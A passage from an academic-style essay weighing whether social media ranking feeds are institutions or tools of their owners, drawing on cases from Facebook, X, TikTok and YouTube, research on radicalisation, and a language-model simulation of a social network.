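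Facebook's case is the best documented because its ranking weights became public. In 2016 the company added emoji reactions such as "Love", "Sad" and "Angry" to the "Like" button. The Washington Post reported in 2021, from documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen, that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each reaction as five likes. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight in stages and in September 2020 set it to zero for "Angry". The company's motive is less clear. De Seta and Friedman presume that strong emotions kept people engaged and so brought in advertising money. Facebook had said in 2017 that a reaction was a stronger sign of what people wanted to see than a like was, and both explanations could be true.

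The evidence on Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, comes from documents, leaks and inference. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk's post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than one by President Biden, and that engineers worked overnight to multiply the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the article bogus. A few weeks later the company published part of its ranking code, and readers found a label that recorded whether a post's author was Musk. The company's engineers said the label was used only for internal statistics, and they deleted it.

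De Seta and Friedman state as fact that Musk has repeatedly altered the system in his own favour, but they report only as an accusation that he boosted right-wing posts after endorsing Donald Trump. The Australian researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found in 2024 that views of Musk's posts rose sharply from about 13 July of that year. Musk endorsed Trump that day, after a gunman shot at him, so interest in Musk's posts might have risen without any change to the code. Whether a tilt in X's feed would also change its users' opinions is a separate question.

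In the most serious case, TikTok withheld a safeguard from some of its users. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful in large numbers, such as videos about sadness, loneliness or extreme dieting. On 4 August 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that TikTok had switched the safeguard off for 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to create a control group. The report drew on a confidential company document from March 2023, which TikTok had handed over in a lawsuit and a court had sealed.

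According to the document quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), staff had sought "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core figures. On 25 January 2022, the company randomly assigned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State, to the control group. He died by suicide within a month. According to a letter that Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published, the company later reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles and nearly 10% broke its own policies.

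Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the letter, accepted that companies commonly test whether a feature works. They objected that TikTok seemed intent on learning how much engagement it would lose by making users safer, and that it had included minors in the test. They also asked what the test had shown about the safeguard's effectiveness and whether the company had considered leaving minors out. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was deeply committed to users' safety, especially that of teenagers, and did not respond to a request for comment on the letter. The reports show that TikTok could turn the safeguard on or off for a chosen share of its users, and that it weighed safety against measuring business results. They cannot show whether the safeguard would have saved the boy's life.

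Documents from an earlier lawsuit also support this view. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that TikTok tested a tool that prompted young users after 60 minutes a day. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, and according to the complaint the company did not return to the problem. A project manager had written that the aim was to improve public trust through media coverage, not to reduce the time people spent. TikTok accused the state that brought the case of taking quotations out of context. The small fall is unsurprising because the tool did not change how the feed ranked videos.

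### The transfer of TikTok's American business

In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations or see the app banned. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data and influence what they saw. The law also ruled out any continuing "operational relationship" between the two businesses, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. President Trump postponed enforcement several times. A deal that closed on 22 January 2026 put the American service under a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC.

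Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture's founding announcement, names three managing investors with 15% each: the technology company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9%. Fortune (2025) reported from an internal memo that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold another 30.1%. Together, ByteDance and these affiliates would own half of the venture, though the affiliates need not vote as ByteDance would like. At least four of the seven directors are American, and one director is Shou Chew, who runs TikTok worldwide.

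Knowing who owns the venture does not settle who controls the ranking. According to the announcement, the venture will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. It also has the final say on moderation. According to the memo quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the retraining is meant to keep the feed "free from outside manipulation". But Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture, which retrains and reviews it only after receiving it. The global TikTok business, still under ByteDance, runs advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States, so the company responsible for what Americans see in the feed does not sell the advertisements shown alongside it.

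"Retraining" could also mean several things. Training the models on American data changes their predictions, so the system may make a different estimate of how long a viewer will watch a clip, but the ranking weights could stay the same. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, raised this kind of doubt in a letter published in May (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He asked whether the licence covered ranking and the assembly of feeds, whether the venture would retrain the whole system or only parts, and which functions ByteDance still controlled. He also doubted that reviewing the code would protect anyone. The system has an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official had earlier cited an estimate by Oracle that a review would take three years.

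The government has taken the venture's word on much of this. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from July, concludes that federal employees may use the app because the venture runs independently of ByteDance. Its summary treats the revision of the algorithm as complete, but the evidence it quotes is a letter of 6 March in which the venture's lawyer wrote that the venture "is retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm.

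Others dispute the venture's independence from ByteDance. Investors in TikTok's competitors have sued the government over the deal, and in the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) they asked a federal appeals court to let a former TikTok employee join them under a pseudonym. He alleges deep and continuing operational ties with ByteDance, a claim that was untested when they filed the motion in March. In August the venture withdrew its security chief from a public discussion with members of Congress about its safeguards, citing litigation over child safety, according to the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026). The committee's chairman said he did not know whether the venture or ByteDance had made the decision.

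Within days of the takeover, many users complained that TikTok was blocking or burying posts critical of President Trump and of immigration raids. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other researchers counted public posts containing chosen keywords before and after the deal. Posts about immigration enforcement fell almost to zero on 25 January, but so did posts about recipes and the Oscars, and numbers recovered about a day later. This pattern fits the server failure that TikTok had reported. The researchers could not see individual users' feeds or rule out that TikTok had limited a small number of posts.

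Three months later, Ibrahim and Girmay looked for a bias in reach. From 3 to 28 April 2026 they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour. The videos came from 67 accounts that took one side or the other on immigration enforcement, Trump, or Israel and Palestine. When the researchers gave each account a single value, they found no gap in reach between the sides. When they pooled all 556,946 hourly readings, they found a gap with a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference) below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But hourly readings of the same video are not independent, so pooling them exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

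The researchers' result rules out moderate or large suppression of one side's accounts in that sample on the topics of Trump and of Israel and Palestine. They had too few videos on immigration enforcement to draw a conclusion. Videos critical of Trump or supportive of the Palestinians drew more reactions per view than those on the other side. This does not suggest that TikTok was hiding them from an audience, but it does not rule out suppression. The researchers had no data from before the takeover, so they could not measure a change. They also did not test whether TikTok demotes individual posts within an account.

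The change of owners has so far produced no measured change in the feed. This is weak evidence against the view that owners govern through it, because the new owners may not have finished retraining the system or may want the same things from it as the old ones. Outsiders have also had no access to the data that would reveal a subtle shift.

### Whether an institution can have an author

Scholars who regard algorithms as institutions can accept all of these cases. Engineers set the weights, but they don't choose which video reaches which viewer, and they often fail to foresee the overall pattern. Even by the higher estimate of heating, about 98% of TikTok's views came through the usual process.

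Facebook's changes to its feed have sometimes had results far from what the company intended. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines several changes to the ranking. In 2021 the company explicitly tried to reduce political content, but the number of political posts that users saw fell by only 0.4 to 0.6%, and politics kept the same share of the feed. A 2018 change, which Facebook had presented as a way to show people more from friends and family, profoundly altered the mix of posts. It therefore seems too strong, at least for Facebook, to say as De Seta and Friedman do that companies know very well what effects their algorithms are likely to have.

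Similarly, before Musk bought Twitter, its researchers compared users on the ranked feed with a randomly chosen group whom the company had kept on a feed without algorithmic ranking. Ibrahim and Girmay report that the study, published in 2022, found that ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries examined. Twitter released the finding itself and said that it did not know the cause. TikTok's control group is similar evidence. The company decided who would get the safeguard, which shows its control, but it ran the test because it did not know how the safeguard would affect its figures.

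The feed's unforeseen effects don't refute Klonick or Gillespie, because a company can govern without foreseeing the results, just as a lottery operator is responsible for a draw it can't predict. But they do weaken the comparison between the feed and a simple tool such as the camera at the letting agency's front door, which does one thing that the agency fully understands.

An institution can also have an author. James Naismith wrote the original 13 rules of basketball in 1891, but people don't regard basketball as merely his instrument. Parliaments write the statutes that North counts among institutions. He also counts enforcement, so even the camera could belong to the institution of renting, whoever installed it. De Seta and Friedman describe an algorithm as a set of rules that people make. A supporter of algorithmic institutions could agree with all of this, because an algorithm can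 be a set of rules even if it doesn't make them.

The strongest counterargument is that a company can change its feed's rules at will. Naismith could not rewrite basketball overnight once thousands of people were playing it. A parliament has to repeal a statute openly, and its members must obey the statute until then. A platform company can change a weight in its ranking without telling anyone, exempt a tenth of its users, or promote a favoured video regardless of its rank. A ranking that depends on what one owner wants this week would not be lasting enough to count as an institution under March and Olsen's definition.

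How much real feeds depend on their owners in this way is partly a factual question. Facebook took more than three years to cut the weight of an angry reaction from five likes to zero, even though its own staff had raised concerns. This suggests that a ranking can be harder to change than its owner's formal power implies. X's ranking may be much easier for Musk to change. TikTok's American feed could provide better evidence than either, if researchers obtain users' viewing histories from before and after the venture finishes retraining it. If the feed kept its character under new owners with different aims, instead of soon changing to suit them, it would look more like an institution than a tool.

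## The view that feeds are a new kind of power

Some scholars argue that feeds govern people through a new kind of power, which theories about laws, firms and markets describe badly. Basketball players know that the game has rules, and a tenant can read the ban on pets in her lease. These scholars think that a feed, by contrast, can govern users who have never seen its rules, accepted them or noticed that there are any, so comparisons with older institutions fail.

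### Sorting like a bureaucracy, adjusting like a market

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade see machine learning as a mixture of two older ways of organising society.

One ingredient is bureaucracy. They draw on the political scientist James Scott, who described how modern states made their populations "legible". Officials gave people surnames to tax them, and rebuilt the streets of Paris to control the city. Such a bureaucracy sorts people into broad classes and ignores most of what makes them different. Machine learning also sorts people, but into much narrower groups, which it revises as new data arrive. Netflix, for instance, divides its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and matches each to some of its thousands of subgenres. A viewer's choices move her between groups and could in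 principle create a new one.

Feeds also resemble markets in that they adjust without anyone deciding each case. When a harvest fails, the price of wheat rises and people buy less bread, although nobody has decided who should go without. A feed adjusts as the system revises its predictions in response to viewers. Farrell and Fourcade say that this feedback works differently from the price system. One difference is that a shopper can see the price of a loaf and compare shops, whereas a TikTok viewer never sees the score that put one video ahead of another.

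The company still chooses the goal, such as keeping people scrolling. In Farrell and Fourcade's view, hierarchy remains but has become harder to see, so platform companies can present the system's selections as people's own wishes.

### Why it matters whether people can see the categories

Farrell and Fourcade's main argument is about how people respond to being sorted. The philosopher Ian Hacking called some classifications "interactive" because people who know about them may change as a result. Suppose a welfare office classes a man with back pain as fit for work. He may come to think of himself that way, or he may appeal or join a campaign to redefine "fit for work", and officials may change the category in response.

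A person can't do any of this if he doesn't know that the category exists. Machine learning systems often assign people to groups without telling them, observe how they react and reassign them. Their reactions still affect the categories, but only as data. A viewer who swipes past a video about dieting changes what the system predicts about her, but she hasn't disputed anything.

American lending is their main example. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by race, gender or marital status. They also practised redlining, treating whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, as bad risks. Farrell and Fourcade say that anyone who looked at a map could see the prejudice. After the law banned discrimination by category, lenders turned to scores that estimated each person's risk. The scores avoided open discrimination, but racial disparities persisted and became harder to see. People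 refused because of where they lived could organise with their neighbours, but people with low scores had no obvious group to join. Some lenders have since used even weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

The contrast is real, but redlining was harder to see than this account suggests. Residents could tell that banks were refusing them, but proving a pattern took years of work by community organisers, notably in Chicago. In 1975 Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which made lenders report where they made home loans. American law also came to require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. Whether people can see how an organisation sorts them therefore depends on law as well as technology.

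Seeing a category does not guarantee a remedy. Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that democratic governments often ignored complaints, especially from marginalised groups, and that authoritarian governments punished people for complaining. But they think visible categories at least give people something to object to.

A viewer is in a weaker position than a rejected loan applicant, who at least knows she was refused. The viewer doesn't know which videos she might have seen, and TikTok's unreliable "Why this video" tool does little to help.

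Farrell and Fourcade nonetheless begin by calling algorithms "major social institutions", and they treat bureaucracy and machine learning as the typical institutions of two periods. Their position is between that of scholars who call algorithms institutions and that of scholars who think the word misleads, because they accept the word but think an institution with hidden categories leaves much less room for politics.

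### Rule by code and the hypernudge

In the 2000s, the sociologist A. Aneesh had drawn a sharper distinction between "algocracy", meaning rule by code, and organising work through bureaucracy, markets or surveillance. His book *Virtual Migration* (2006) was about programmers in India who worked online for American companies. A clerk in a bureaucracy follows a rule because she knows it and accepts her superiors' authority. A trader responds to prices, and a worker under surveillance behaves because someone may be watching. In an algocracy, the software allows only certain actions. If an online form won't go through without a postcode, the person filling it in has to enter one, whether or not she knows of a rule about postcodes or respects whoever made it.

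Aneesh's idea fits the outer layers of an app well. For example, a man could not break Bumble's first-move rule by being rude or forgetful. The idea fits ranking less well, because TikTok viewers can still search for videos that the feed never shows them.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung offers a concept that does fit ranking. It builds on the nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous. A nudge steers people by arranging their options, without forbidding any of them or making them much more costly. A cafeteria that puts fruit at the front and cake at the back nudges its customers towards fruit. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argued that software which analyses large amounts of data steers people in a similar way, but keeps changing the arrangement. It adjusts what each person sees in response to what that person does, sends data back to its designer,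 and adjusts further as it detects trends across the whole population, all of which the For You feed does.

*Hypernudge* is about software that guides people's decisions, such as a feed, rather than software that makes decisions automatically, such as a program that rejects loan applications. A feed highlights some items, which channels people's attention in directions that the "choice architect" prefers. In a later article, *Algorithmic Regulation*, Yeung suggested that continuous data collection and adjustment in pursuit of a goal may be giving rise to a "new system of social ordering".

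*Algocracy as Hypernudging*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, connects the two ideas. It finds Yeung's worry about freedom close to its author's own worry that algorithmic governance threatens human agency, although Yeung reaches hers through regulatory theory and behavioural economics.

Both concepts are compatible with the view that companies govern and the feed is their tool, because in Aneesh's account someone wrote the code, and in Yeung's the choice architect has preferences. The two concepts add that this tool, unlike a written rule, affects the behaviour of people who have never heard of it.

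### A marriage and a category without a name

In his philosophy dissertation *Mindless Scrolls* (2024), László Kőszeghy argues that such power undermines the standard theory of social reality, which he takes mainly from Searle. According to that theory, things like money and marriage exist only because people collectively recognise them.

He begins by stating that view as strongly as he can: everything in human society depends on collective recognition, directly or indirectly. A recession can go unnoticed for months, but it still depends on recognition indirectly, because there could be no recession without money, and money depends on recognition. He also allows that people may recognise something unconsciously, or be mistaken about who qualifies for it.

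His test case is his own entry in Google's advertising settings, which listed him as "Married". He wasn't married and had never told Google that he was. Google explained in the settings that his activity resembled that of people who had said they were married. While he was writing the chapter, his label alternated between "Married" and "In a Relationship".

Marriage itself works differently. On Searle's account, people accept rules about who may marry and what rights and duties follow. The philosopher Ásta puts more weight on the person with authority to marry people. On her account, a couple is married even if the official who married them wrongly judged them eligible. But the official has this authority only because other people recognise it. Neither account explains Google's label. Nobody with recognised authority conferred it on Kőszeghy, and the public has no shared rule about who is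 "Married" in Google's sense. Even if everyone learned about the category, it would go on working as before.

He considers several ways recognition might enter indirectly. Users accept Google's terms of service, but Google could build the same category from data that the terms never mention. Google's engineers know about the category, but because the system learns, they cause its categories without deciding exactly what those categories contain. When the journalist Alexis Madrigal investigated Netflix's film genres in 2014, he found that two stars of the 1950s television series *Perry Mason* ranked above Meryl Streep. Netflix's Todd Yellin, who led work on the system, called the result "inexplicable with human logic".

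The last possibility is that Google's "Married" category depends on real marriage, much as recessions depend on money. Kőszeghy accepts that it does, because the system learned from people who had said they were married. But the category tracks a pattern of behaviour, and it could go on doing so if everyone stopped marrying. Other categories lack even this link. David Bamman and colleagues (2014) had software group more than 10,000 Twitter authors by the words they used, without telling it what groups to look for. Some of the 20 resulting clusters consisted mostly of men or mostly of women, but they did not match any category that people already used, and the researchers numbered them.

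A feed could contain groups of the same kind. Suppose people who finish slow videos of furniture repair late at night also tend to finish videos about lighthouses. A system that learned this could start showing lighthouse videos to anyone who watched the repairs. The group would have no name, and neither its members nor TikTok's staff would know it existed.

| | Marriage | Google's "Married" | The unnamed group of viewers |
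|---|---|---|---|
| What makes someone a member | A ceremony or registration that others accept | Activity like that of people who said they were married | Viewing like that of other members |
| What membership brings | Rights and duties, such as a share of debts | Adverts aimed at married people | Lighthouse videos |
| How a member leaves | Divorce, or a spouse's death | By behaving differently online | By watching other things |
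| Whether it needs collective recognition | Yes | No, though it grew out of something that does | No |

Kőszeghy concludes that categories like the last two are social even if nobody recognises them. They affect large groups and would not exist if people had not built the systems. Like marriage, they also depend on a representation of the people in them, but this representation takes the form of data and code. He therefore rejects the claim of some theorists that algorithms bring about the "end of the social". In his view, collective recognition is only one of several ways of being social.

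He concedes that the change may be one of degree. Leibniz proposed in the 17th century that Prussia should collect statistics under 56 headings, and long before machine learning, marketing agencies were sorting customers into types that the customers had never heard of. His account of categories may also not fit TikTok well, because the company has not disclosed whether its system puts viewers into groups. A recommender can instead represent each viewer as a long list of numbers and make predictions from it. The lighthouse group would then be a set of people with similar numbers. The argument about recognition would still hold, but it would be harder to say that the system had created a category.

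### Power over people who have agreed to nothing

Kőszeghy defines power as the capacity to get other people to do what one wants. On this definition power requires intention, so someone who starts a fire by accident doesn't exercise power over the neighbours who run from it. He leaves open whether an algorithm could itself hold power, and mostly attributes it to platform engineers.

Kőszeghy builds on the work of the philosopher Åsa Burman, who distinguishes two kinds of social power that depend directly on collective recognition. One consists of rights and duties, such as a manager's right to dismiss staff. The other comes from ideals. People who seem closer to the ideal of a good student, for example, get more trust and opportunities. Kőszeghy argues that software can exercise both kinds of power without recognition, but that recognition makes them more effective. If a university scores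 its lecturers automatically, the scores can affect promotions without the lecturers' knowledge, but lecturers who know about the scores will try to raise them.

He argues that nudging through a feed is different because recognition isn't needed and doesn't help. Nobody has a duty to watch a recommended video, and there is no ideal viewer to live up to. The company wants people to keep watching, often with no particular video in mind, and for that they only have to be predictable.

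The claim that recognition doesn't help seems too strong. TikTok asks new users to pick topics they like, and a viewer who understands that the feed learns from her may choose more carefully what she likes and follows to improve it. Her extra signals should make the predictions better and could keep her watching longer. Recognition can also work against the company's aim, because a viewer who knows about the "Not Interested" button can use it to see less of a topic.

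Kőszeghy's boldest claim is that some nudging works without any intentional action by the person nudged. The claim rests on his reading of the complaint that algorithms bypass "reflection", which he takes to mean the thought that goes into acting intentionally, whether willingly or not. He rejects two other readings because they don't distinguish algorithms from older forms of power. One is that users don't know about the power over them, but the same can be true of schools and newspapers. The other is that nobody addresses the users as people, but propaganda can also shape how people think of themselves without addressing them directly.

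He explains this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. A keen student wants to rest, but she also wants good grades, and she wants her desire for good grades to win. A frightened student would rather be someone who rests, but decides to study to avoid punishment. Kőszeghy thinks both students act intentionally, because both take a view on which desire should move them. Someone scrolling through a feed may not. She may be what Frankfurt called a "wanton", who follows whatever desire comes along without caring which. Or she may resemble his unwilling addict, whose desire wins although she wishes it wouldn't. For the second case, Kőszeghy cites the technology critic Tristan Harris, who describes opening one YouTube video after lunch, determined to stop there, and coming to his senses three hours later.

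Many people will recognise this description, but it doesn't show that scrolling is unintentional. Kőszeghy compares scrolling to a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer, but a viewer swipes because she wants to see the next video, whereas the knee jerk doesn't depend on what the patient wants. Most philosophers would call the swipe an intentional action, even if she later regrets it. Kőszeghy himself hedges, writing at one point that such nudging needs no "paradigmatic" intentional action. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a feed can steer people who have no settled view about whether they want to be watching.

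Kőszeghy recognises that this power is not unique to software. Sweets by the till also work on impulse, but a feed can learn which impulses each person has.

### Whether an institution needs recognition

If power can work without anyone recognising it, there are two ways to respond.

Someone who accepts Searle's definition can say that feeds are not institutions. Searle imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory, at first too high for outsiders to climb. The wall crumbles until only a line of stones is left, but people still treat the line as a boundary they have no right to cross. Searle sees an institution only at this later stage, when the boundary works through recognition. The feed resembles the high wall. It affects what people watch by putting some videos in front of them, whatever they think of the feed. Membership of the lighthouse group gives nobody a right or a duty,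 and nobody can break its rules or complain that someone else has. On this view, Kőszeghy has described something social and powerful that is not an institution. Searle treated recessions similarly, as consequences of institutions.

The other response is that Searle's definition is too narrow. For more than a decade, American lenders relied on credit scores that borrowers had no general right to see. A borrower who had never heard of the scores could still pay more for a mortgage because of her own score. It would be strange to say that credit scoring became an institution only when borrowers found out about it. Farrell and Fourcade take their idea of an institution from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who wrote that institutions "do the classifying". If a lasting system that sorts people and distributes opportunities accordingly is an institution, then a feed can be one even if the people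 it sorts do not recognise it as one.

The credit example supports a smaller change to Searle's theory than it first appears to. Borrowers didn't know about the scores, but lenders did. They treated a score as a good reason to refuse a loan and expected other lenders to do the same. That is still collective recognition, though only among lenders. The lighthouse group has no such community. Dropping recognition without replacing it would bring back the problem of the speed bump and the supermarket shelf, which also steer people who have agreed to nothing.

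A feed could still fit Searle's definition even if its categories are hidden. The US tax authority uses a secret formula to choose which returns to examine, yet taxpayers recognise the authority and its right to check. Similarly, people might recognise the For You feed as a whole, as the many creators who discuss it seem to, without knowing any of its categories. Kőszeghy's argument is about the categories and the nudges, so it leaves open whether people recognise the feed itself in a way that would make it an institution.

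His argument also assumes that the feed has power over its viewers. He quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she would not otherwise do. If the viewer who likes furniture repair would have looked for lighthouses anyway, then the feed saved her some searching but, by Dahl's standard, had no power over what she chose.

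## The view that feeds mostly follow what people want

Whether a feed has power over a viewer, in Dahl's sense, depends on what she would have watched without it. Researchers studying online shops faced the same problem before TikTok existed. Analysts used to count clicks on recommended products and conclude that recommendations produced 10 to 30% of a site's activity and revenue. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why such figures are probably too high. A customer who comes to Amazon for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but if she needed a hat anyway, she might have found the same page by searching.

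Sceptics think that much of what critics blame on feeds comes from tastes people already have, and that a recommender system mostly finds things to suit those tastes. They have tested this mainly on political extremism on YouTube, where critics made the boldest claims. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful means of radicalising people.

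### Supply and demand on YouTube

The political scientists Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, explained the growth of far-right video by supply and demand. On the supply side, YouTube made political broadcasting cheap. One person with a laptop camera can produce an hour of talk in an hour, and fans can pay for it directly. The Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from donations on the crowdfunding site Patreon. Recommendations also matter in this account, because they match obscure creators with people who already want them.

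Munger and Phillips argued that an audience for far-right views could have existed before far-right videos appeared. They pointed to people, especially men, who had lost work or social ties and had a lot of free time. Broadcasters had offered these people nothing close to their opinions, so when the videos appeared, they switched to them.

Munger and Phillips then looked at the viewing figures of 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into conservatives, an openly white nationalist "alt-right" and an "alt-lite" in between. Views of the two more extreme groups rose for several years, then fell steeply from mid-2017, even though their creators were uploading more. Views of the conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. YouTube began demoting far-right videos only in January 2019, so that change cannot explain the fall. Munger and Phillips suggested that many conservatives had watched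 the far right because they could find nothing closer to their views, and left when mainstream conservatives arrived on YouTube. They offered this only as a hypothesis that fits the trends.

The fall in views after 2017 counts against the idea that the recommender was steadily pulling people towards extremes, since that pull should have continued. It doesn't show that the recommender had no effect, because YouTube could have changed its ranking without announcing it. Munger and Phillips themselves say that outsiders can never be sure whether a video's views come from people's interest or from the algorithm. They also criticised a study that found many alt-right commenters had earlier been active on milder channels, a finding that shows people moved but not why. An early version of their paper called the account given by the recommender's critics the "Zombie Bite" theory. Horta Ribeiro (2019),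 one of the study's researchers, responded to that version and granted that it had touched on a key issue.

### Who watched extreme videos

Much of the earlier research had implicated the recommender, including six of the seven studies on extremist content in *Systematic review*, a survey of work on YouTube's recommendations. But some of this evidence shows only that users could reach extremist videos, not how many did. One study, for example, found that users could get from videos made to counter extremism to extremist ones within two clicks.

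Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded both what people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension log their viewing. About 6% watched anything from a channel that scholars had classed as extremist, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. The heaviest viewers tended to have expressed strong hostility to women in a survey two years earlier. About 85% of the views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel, and nearly half of the views followed a link from outside YouTube.

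The researchers also defined the popular idea of a "rabbit hole" strictly. They counted only cases in which a viewer followed a recommendation to a more extreme channel than the one she was watching. The new channel had to be extremist or "alternative", their term for milder fringe channels, and she could not already subscribe to it or to any other of its type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of all video visits. Even so, if 3% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users had the same experience, that would be about 7.5 million people.

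The team treated its figure as a minimum, partly because the extension did not cover phones. The team also could not tell whether resentment came before the viewing. Before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, the system might have introduced some of these people to the channels they later subscribed to. In Newswise's *Subscriptions Fuel Extreme YouTube Video Views*, Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, objected that YouTube still hosted the videos for free and funnelled them to subscribers.

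Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's taste. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right news. For each person, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same data on all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

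On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, although a few remained on the homepage.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing people to extremes in early 2023, when the team ran the experiment. But the researchers are too generous in calling the gap between the two paths the person's "preference", because some of the videos the person had watched may themselves have come from YouTube's recommendations. The result also fits badly with the idea that a recommender only follows its users. If YouTube offers far-right viewers more moderate videos than they would choose, it is steering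 them, though in a direction most critics would welcome.

More recent research challenges the demand account in another way. Munger's *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024) made audience measurement central to its theory, since creators learn from likes and view counts what their viewers respond to. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, tested whether creators mostly follow their audiences in this way. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their support for groups that break the law or use violence over issues such as abortion. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with those of 286 whose views had changed little.

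Channels popular with the 52 used much angrier language. The researchers found that changes in what creators produced mostly came before changes in what audiences watched. Among the people who became more extreme, anger also spread from audience to creator. The finding counts against the simple view that demand drives supply. It is weaker evidence about recommendations, because the comparison did not isolate their effect, and 52 people is a small group. We should also expect production to lead to some extent, because people can't watch a video before someone has made it.

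### How much harmful content people see

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 commentary in Nature, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues used findings like these to argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see, and how far algorithms are to blame. They think critics often quote large numbers without giving the total they are part of. Before the 2016 election, for example, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in its news feed. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the commentary, told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, 2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

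Budak and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which changing people's feeds barely altered their political attitudes. They concede that feedback between users and algorithms makes the two hard to separate, and that harm may be greater outside the United States and Western Europe, where companies spend less on moderation. They still want to hold companies responsible for what reaches the small groups who consume the most. Allen and Rand (2024), in *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, describe a vigorous academic debate in which another commentary in Nature called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

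That debate is mostly about false and extreme content. A feed that never showed anyone white nationalist content could still greatly influence which songs, recipes or ideas of a good body millions of people come across, so low exposure to extremism is not evidence for or against that wider influence.

### A network of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) extended the sceptical case from what people watch to how whole networks develop. They built an artificial social network with 500 users. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to simulate each user, with a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, share someone else's post or follow another user. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts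 by strangers.

The network divided along party lines. Its average score over five runs was −0.84, on a scale from −1, where everyone follows only their own side, to +1, where everyone follows only the other side. Followers were also distributed very unequally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one user has them all, was 0.83. More partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

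Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including hiding follower counts and showing more posts from the other side. None solved all three problems. They concluded that the way such networks grow may cause the problems. People share what provokes them, sharing brings a post's writer more followers, and those followers share the next post.

The results partly support the sceptics, since division appeared without any software that learned individual tastes. But Larooij and Törnberg go too far in saying the basic model has no recommendation algorithm, because choosing strangers' posts by popularity is a simple form of recommendation. In this model, ranking by popularity caused much of the inequality but little of the division. When they showed the newest posts by strangers instead, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.51, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203.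 Users still mostly followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a pattern, but not that the same process produces it on X or TikTok. Language models are also trained on a great deal of writing about how Republicans and Democrats behave, so a model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans because its training data describes Republicans doing so. Two other language models gave broadly the same results, but they were also trained on human writing.

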